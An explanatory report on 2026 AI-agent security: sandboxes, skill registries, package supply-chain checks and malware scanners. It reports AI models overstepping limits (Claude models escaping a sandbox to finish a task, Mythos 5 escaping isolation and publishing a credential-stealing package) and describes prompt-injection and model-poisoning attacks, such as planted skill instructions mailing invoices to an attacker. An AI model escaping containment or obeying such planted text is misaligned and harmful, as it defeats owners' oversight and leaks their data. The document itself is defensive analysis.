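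The NemoClaw network fault that became public the same week was outside the sandbox. NemoClaw can run language models on the owner's computer through a program called Ollama, and it left Ollama open to outside requests with no login. Researchers showed that a malicious web page could use this to add lasting instructions to the model. ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026) credits the discovery to Cyera's Oasis Identity Research. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity.

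Reports differ on the fix because they appeared a few days apart. ClawBeat's summary from 25 August describes a fix for macOS and Linux but none for Windows, and The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) also places the fault in the Windows set-up. Two days later, eSecurity Planet reported that NVIDIA had patched it. Updating doesn't necessarily remove malicious instructions already added to the model, so affected owners should also reinstall it.

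Even a perfectly working sandbox would not have stopped the agent from following the attacker's instructions in this case, because they were part of the model's own set-up. It would still have limited what the agent could do to carry them out. This was a demonstration, and none of these reports describes an attack on real users.

OpenClaw's own container sandbox has also needed many repairs. In May, researchers published further findings about OpenClaw under the name Claw Chain. A later Trail of Bits audit found no critical flaws.

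A sandbox can't contain untrusted code that runs before the sandbox starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that project files in Claude Code could run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing those files.

Anthropic concludes from its own failures that established isolation tools are more dependable than newly written ones. The hypervisors, gVisor and the Linux kernel's built-in restrictions have been dependable, while the part that failed in its most serious incident was a network filter it had written itself. OpenShell is also new, and its flaws fit this pattern. The evidence comes mostly from one company's account of its own products, but Anthropic had little to gain by blaming its own code. Established tools may also contain undiscovered flaws. Still,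 it makes sense for a small project like NanoClaw to build on existing containers instead of creating its own isolation boundary.

These cases can't show which product is safest, because researchers examined different parts of each one and put in different amounts of effort. A sandbox with a flaw rated 9.9 is still no worse than having no sandbox, because an attacker has to exploit the flaw and find a victim who hasn't updated. A malicious skill doesn't have to meet either condition in OpenClaw's default configuration.

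An agent may escape its sandbox even without an attacker. Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. More capable models make fewer careless mistakes, but they are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block. A sandbox that was strong enough for an ordinary script may therefore need to be reassessed when the owner switches to a newer model.

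### Sending the wrong mail

No form of isolation can stop an agent from misusing access it needs for its job. Suppose the only malicious part of the invoice skill is a plain-text instruction to email a copy of every invoice to an "archive" address. The owner has allowed the agent to send mail, so the mail tool has a valid login and the network rules permit connections to the mail server. The agent sends the invoices to the attacker while every part of the sandbox works as intended. This would happen in a container, in a virtual machine or on a separate computer.

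Data theft through a hijacked agent is also hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic points out that when hostile text makes an agent send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

The owner can narrow the agent's permission to send email. An agent that handles invoices may need to write only to the accountant, so the program that holds the mail login can block email to anyone else. An agent that answers strangers can't be limited to a short list of recipients, but it could save drafts for the owner to send. Even with one permitted recipient, a planted instruction can make the agent send the accountant an invoice with the wrong bank details. Approval prompts and designs like CaMeL can catch some of the attacks that these limits don't prevent.

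## Tests of checks made before installation

A sandbox limits what a malicious add-on can do once it runs. Checks made before installation try to keep it off the computer, and most are free to turn on. They would have protected many people from the known package attacks, but they do much less against malicious skills, whose harmful part can be written in plain English.

### What each check stops

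With a lock file, the installer ignores a new malicious release. It also checks each file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) and rejects a file that someone has replaced without changing the version number. PyPI warns that "pip freeze", a common way to list a project's packages, doesn't create a lock file because it records no hashes. For build pipelines, PyPI recommends fixed identifiers over version labels, since an attacker can point a label at different code, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's. Pinning doesn't help if the pinned version was already malicious, and it keeps old flaws in place until someone updates the pinned version.

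Waiting a few days before installing a new release gives other people time to find malware in it. PyPI recommends setting this delay, called a dependency cooldown, for the whole computer, so that Python installers skip any release newer than, for example, three days. Even a one-day delay would have been enough for the known attacks, since the malicious Telnyx release was on PyPI for 3 hours and 42 minutes and Cline's bad release was available for about eight hours. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has waited 24 hours by default since April 2026, according to the technical blogger Robert. npm's own delay setting, described in Socket's *npm Introduces minimumReleaseAge and Bulk OIDC Configuration* (2026), is off by default.

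The delay also postpones security fixes. An owner who waited three days to install the OpenClaw release that fixed CVE-2026-25253 would have been vulnerable to malicious links for three more days. PyPI therefore advises people to combine the delay with a tool that checks for known flaws. Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security fixes by default.

Delaying installation works partly because other people install new releases sooner and run into the malware first. The LiteLLM malware was discovered when it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, and if everyone had waited three days, that crash would have come three days later. Automated scans can find malware before anyone installs it, so a delay would still help if everyone delayed, but probably less than the record so far suggests.

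npm version 12, released on 8 July 2026, switches off install scripts by default, which stops code that runs during installation (Gooding, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, 2026). Projects can still allow scripts for packages they trust (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026), because some packages need to compile part of their code on the user's machine. Previously, a dependency fetched directly from a Git repository could run code during installation even with scripts switched off (GitHub, *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available*, 2026). GitHub added a setting to prevent this in February, but at first left it off so that existing projects would keep working.

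Trusted publishing lets maintainers publish packages without a permanent token that a thief could steal and use later. Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that an npm maintainer names the repository and the build process that may publish a package. When that process runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a credential that expires within minutes.

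Packages released through npm trusted publishing carry a signed record of their source and build environment, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). The record can expose a release that someone uploaded from elsewhere with a stolen token, but only if the user or the installer checks it. It does not show whether the code is safe.

With staged publishing, a newer option on npm, the pipeline submits a release and a maintainer approves it using two-factor authentication. The maintainer can approve it only after npm has scanned it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduces tokens that can submit releases but can't publish them. These tokens can still change which existing version users receive by default, so maintainers have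 to protect them as carefully as other tokens.

Scanning tries to recognise the malicious code itself. A scanner can compare files with known malware, search for suspicious patterns, use a language model to judge the contents, or run the code and observe what it does. Running the code reveals the most but is also the most dangerous method. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 escaped its isolation and published a credential-stealing package on PyPI, on the mistaken assumption that it was still in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner, and stole the scanner's credentials.

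### The checks applied to three attacks

The table shows whether each check would have protected someone who installed or updated the package during the attack, if the check had been in place beforehand.

| Check | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Cline, February 2026 | agent-framework, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version with file hashes | Yes | Yes, though few people keep a lock file for a command-line tool | Yes |
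| Three-day delay | Yes; PyPI acted in about two and a half hours | Yes; Cline replaced the release after eight hours | Yes; both releases were gone within an hour |
| Install scripts off | No; the code ran when a program loaded it or Python started | Yes; only the install script had changed | No; the code ran when Python started |
| Trusted publishing, with no stored tokens | Probably; the attackers used a stored token | Probably; the attacker used a stored token | Unknown; the attacker's way in is unexplained |
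| Signed build record | Only if the installer had required one | Only if the installer had required one | Only if the installer had required one |
| Scanning | Too late for the first downloads | Probably not; the script installed legitimate software | Too late for the first downloads |

Pinning and delays are the only checks that would have worked in all three cases. They are also the ones users can set without waiting for a maintainer or registry to act.

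Trusted publishing would probably have stopped the attacks on LiteLLM and Cline, though the attackers had apparently been inside both build pipelines. Short-lived credentials would have forced them to act while a release job was running, which is harder but possible. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), by SLSA, a project that maintains a standard for build records, describes how attackers did this in May to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. They used an outsider's proposed change to tamper with files that the release job later reused, took that job's identity token and published directly to npm. Cline's release job had a similar weakness.

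The three cases favour delays because all three attacks ended quickly. The imitation Paperclip skills on skills.sh were harmful for about three weeks, and a user would not have noticed postmark-mcp's hidden copying in an afternoon. Pinning would have protected people who already had a clean version of either add-on.

### ClawHub's scanning

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by March 2026 ClawHub had added two stronger checks to its early filter on names and descriptions. VirusTotal compares a skill's files with known malware, and a language model analyses the code. The checks also look for passwords written into the code and obvious prompt injections.

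These checks run after publication, so a skill can reach users before the result is in. VirusTotal's signatures are most useful against known malware, and most ClawHavoc skills contained no malware themselves. Guo and colleagues add that the scans don't establish whether a skill's description matches what its code does, and that they examine each skill alone, although two harmless-looking skills can do damage together. For example, one skill might collect private notes for a summary and another might post summaries online.

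*SkillProbe* tests a stricter system on 2,500 ClawHub skills, using eight families of language models. The system checks for dangerous code, compares each skill's description with its code, and looks for risky combinations of skills. More than 90% of the most popular skills failed. This figure counts the system's own verdicts, so it doesn't measure the share of skills that are malicious or the system's detection rate. In the first stage, an objection from any one checker blocks a skill, so each added checker can add false alarms. If five independent checkers each wrongly blocked 5% of harmless skills, together they would block about 23% of them.

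The result shows that popular skills often have broad access or incomplete descriptions. A registry that blocked all such skills would lose most of the ones people use it for.

### How well skill scanners work

To test a scanner, researchers need skills they already know are malicious or harmless. Recall is the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Many papers combine precision P and recall R into one number, F1, which is 2PR/(P+R). A scanner with 80% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 80%.

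The largest test, *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), ran 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Only 703 of the malicious skills came from public sites. Another 27 were existing test samples, and the researchers generated the remaining 3,214 by putting known attacks into legitimate skills. They kept a generated skill only if a real agent carried out the harmful behaviour in an isolated container.

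No tool built for skills had an F1 above 88.6%. The strongest caught 98.4% of the skills with malicious code, but its recall fell sharply when the attack was in the written instructions or tried to control the agent. Tools built for other purposes did worse. Package scanners missed malicious instructions, prompt-injection detectors missed malicious code, and one tool with high recall also flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

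*MalSkillBench* also shows how much the choice of test skills matters. VirusTotal's recall differed by 66 percentage points between two sets of malicious skills. It ranked near the bottom on the broader set and at the top on the skills from public sites, 81% of which came from two accounts. A registry that tested scanners only on last winter's attacks would therefore choose VirusTotal, even though its recall is much lower on a broader range of malicious skills.

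The generated skills correct this bias but may introduce another, because an attacker who has to fool real people may write differently from a program that fills in categories. Guo and colleagues also found that 75.8% of the generated prompt injections worked, compared with 94.5% of the code attacks, so text attacks are less reliable as well as harder to detect.

*SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether small models running on a local computer can detect malicious skills, which matters to companies that don't want to send private skills to an outside service. Ordinary software first gathers suspicious passages. One call to a small model then identifies the skill's purpose, and another judges whether the suspicious behaviour fits it. The F1 was 0.905 on MalSkillBench and 0.966 on a second benchmark, but 0.807 on a set built from the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues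 had confirmed on public registries.

The last figure is the most relevant to a registry, because real attackers wrote those skills. If precision and recall were equal, the scanner missed about one in five malicious skills, and about one in five of its alarms was wrong. Wenbo Guo is an author of both MalSkillBench and *SkillLite*, which is another reason to give more weight to the result on the third set. The system took 19 to 29 seconds per skill. At 27 seconds per skill, one computer would need about three weeks to check 66,000 skills, so computing time is not the main obstacle.

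*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a presentation skill whose instructions require a "backup" after editing. The backup script sends the file to an outside server. The instruction looks routine and the script looks like any upload tool, so a scanner has to connect them to detect the theft. The paper's scanner, SCS, is meant to make this connection. It uses a language model to translate the instructions into simple program steps, joins these to the skill's code, and applies fixed rules to trace where private data goes.

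SCS was tested on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. Averaged over five language models, recall was 95.2%, precision 80.2% and accuracy 85.6%. These figures imply that SCS flagged about 24% of the harmless skills, or 28 of 117. The precision figure depends on half of the test skills being malicious, and would be lower if a smaller share were.

Zhao and colleagues then used SCS to select candidates from 66,157 ClawHub skills. After test runs and manual review, they confirmed 627 as malicious, or 0.95% of the total. This is a minimum for ClawHub, because they did not check the skills that SCS passed over. The earlier surveys lacked a confirmed count for a large ClawHub collection.

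### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, of which 0.2% are malicious. Its scanner catches 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless | 1,996 | 97,804 | 99,800 |
| Total | 2,186 | 97,814 | 100,000 |

Only 190 of the 2,186 alarms are right, or about 9%. The scanner is wrong about a small share of harmless skills, but there are 499 harmless skills for every malicious one. The general formula for the share of correct alarms is

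pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of skills that are malicious, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. In a test where half of the skills are malicious, the same scanner would be right in about 98% of its alarms. Precision figures from balanced benchmarks therefore don't carry over to a registry.

At 15 minutes per alarm, one reviewer would need about 14 working weeks to clear the 2,186 alarms. Guo and colleagues cite a rise to more than 500 new skills a day on major platforms. At the rates in the example, 500 new skills would produce about 11 alarms, which would take less than three hours to review. At the 24% false-alarm rate from Zhao and colleagues' test, they would produce about 120 alarms a day, and the registry would need four full-time reviewers. A registry also has to scan updates, since many attackers add the harmful part later, and this would add to either total.

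For a registry, the false-alarm rate can therefore matter more than the last few points of recall. In the example, lowering it from 2% to 0.2% would make almost half of the alarms correct. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would find ten more malicious skills but leave the share of correct alarms at about 9%.

Running a second scanner on the flagged skills can still leave many false alarms. When Holzbauer and colleagues took skills that two scanners had both rated high-risk and compared them with their projects, very few still looked suspicious. If the second scanner had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 82% of the skills that both flagged would be malicious. An alarm is therefore a poor reason to delete a skill automatically or ban its publisher. A registry can instead hold a new skill until someone has looked at it, which delays an honest publisher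 by a day without damaging their reputation.

The absence of an alarm is more informative. In the example, about 1 in 9,800 unflagged skills is malicious, compared with 1 in 500 before the scan. This lower rate holds only while attackers behave like those in the test. A careful attacker can run a public scanner on a skill before uploading it and rewrite the skill until the scanner no longer flags it.

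### Failures in publishing and pinning

In 2026, researchers also found faults in checks that many people had assumed were reliable. One fault, which Bloom Security called SlugFest, affected trusted publishing on npm. npm identified the trusted repository by its name instead of the permanent number GitHub gives it. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, a stranger could sometimes register the old name and publish new versions of the package without stealing any credentials.

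Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined monthly downloads, according to Zorz. GitHub already retires the names of some heavily used repositories, and Bloom left those out of its count. It tested the whole attack on packages it controlled. The malicious release would carry a valid build record naming the attacker's repository. That repository would have the old, trusted name, so the record would look right to anyone who didn't compare the permanent ID numbers.

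Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. GitHub last replied to Bloom on 8 July and did not answer six later messages. On 2 October, GitHub announced that a new trusted-publishing arrangement now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it, and that the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub told Zorz that the expiry "limits the risk of trusting a repository or project name that changes ownership". It did not say whether the change also covers arrangements that maintainers had already used, which are the ones established packages depend on. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

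The other fault was in how programming agents handled pinned plugins. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) had warned in August that plugin updates were not verified, so reinstalling a plugin could deliver whatever was in its repository at the time. Some marketplaces tried to prevent this by reviewing a plugin and pinning the exact version reviewed. On 17 September, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned to the reviewed version.

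Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically, so a harmless plugin could become malicious without the user doing anything. AIR had reported the flaw to the companies in June, and Trent lists their responses. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had no fix for the Copilot program when AIR published. Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it and directed users to its newer product, Antigravity, so people who keep using Gemini CLI have no fix.

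AIR sells a protected marketplace and told readers that its customers were unaffected, so its description of the danger warrants some caution. But the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real. AIR is also right that a marketplace can't fully fix it, because the missing check belongs in the program that installs the plugin. A hash in a Python lock file is stronger because the installer itself computes the hash of the file it received and stops if it doesn't match the one in the lock file.

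A malicious package can have a valid signed build record. On 1 June, attackers used a Red Hat maintainer's account to publish more than 30 npm packages containing a credential-stealing worm. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that npm's trusted publishing accepted the releases and that their build records were valid. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised package with valid records. As in the AsyncAPI attack, the records named the true origin, but attackers had gained control of it. To reject such packages, an installer would need a stricter rule, such as accepting only builds from a project's protected main branch, and someone would have to write that rule for each package.

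### Who bears the cost

PyPI depends on donations and outside help. Alpha-Omega, an outside funder, supports PyPI's safety engineer and the Python Software Foundation's security developer, and PyPI ended its report on LiteLLM with a request for sponsors. Trusted outside reporters can trigger an automatic quarantine, as they did with Telnyx, but that quarantine still came almost two hours after the first report. To review packages faster, PyPI would need more people or would have to accept blocking some honest packages by mistake. npm belongs to GitHub, which has much more money, so the four-month wait for the SlugFest fix is harder to excuse.

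These measures take maintainers' time and expose them to personal risk. Staged publishing adds a step to every release and gives attackers a new target, the maintainer's approval. Adventures in Nodeland, a blog by a maintainer of Node.js, describes a campaign in which attackers contacted several well-known maintainers and urged them to install fake "review software". Trusted publishing works only with a few large build services. Robert points out that people who publish from elsewhere must keep using tokens, and that the arrangement concentrates risk in those services. From January 2027, npm plans to block direct publishing with tokens that bypass two-factor authentication. The remaining token users will then have to change how they work, and a volunteer with one small package may find it easier to stop publishing.

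Users can make the easiest effective checks, but their agents increasingly choose what to install. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) gives two to three installations a day for developer machines, or at most about 90 a month. The numbers agree only if that rate applies to each of the five or so agents on such a machine. Bloom sells protection against this risk, and its customers may not be typical. But even 70 packages a month is too many for a user to read the code of each one.

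A hijacked agent can also recommend a malicious package. Trent recounts a case that Google's Mandiant team reported in September. An attacker took over an active session with a programming assistant, which then recommended a poisoned package from PyPI. The resulting worm spread through about 100 of a company's internal repositories.

A delay set for the whole computer automatically applies to installations by both the owner and the agent. But according to PyPI, a user can override the delay for a single installation, and an agent that can run any command can do the same. The agent could also allow a blocked install script because it seems necessary for its task. Companies can prevent this by routing all installations through a server that enforces the rules outside the agent's reach, but most people who run OpenClaw at home won't set one up.

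Defaults matter most for people who have never heard of these attacks. They and their agents got some protection when npm turned off install scripts and pnpm introduced a one-day wait. These changes inconvenience developers whose packages need scripts and users who want a new release the same day, but both can make exceptions. Skill registries could start with a short wait before an update reaches users and a hash that the agent checks on arrival, neither of which requires anyone to decide whether an English sentence is malicious.
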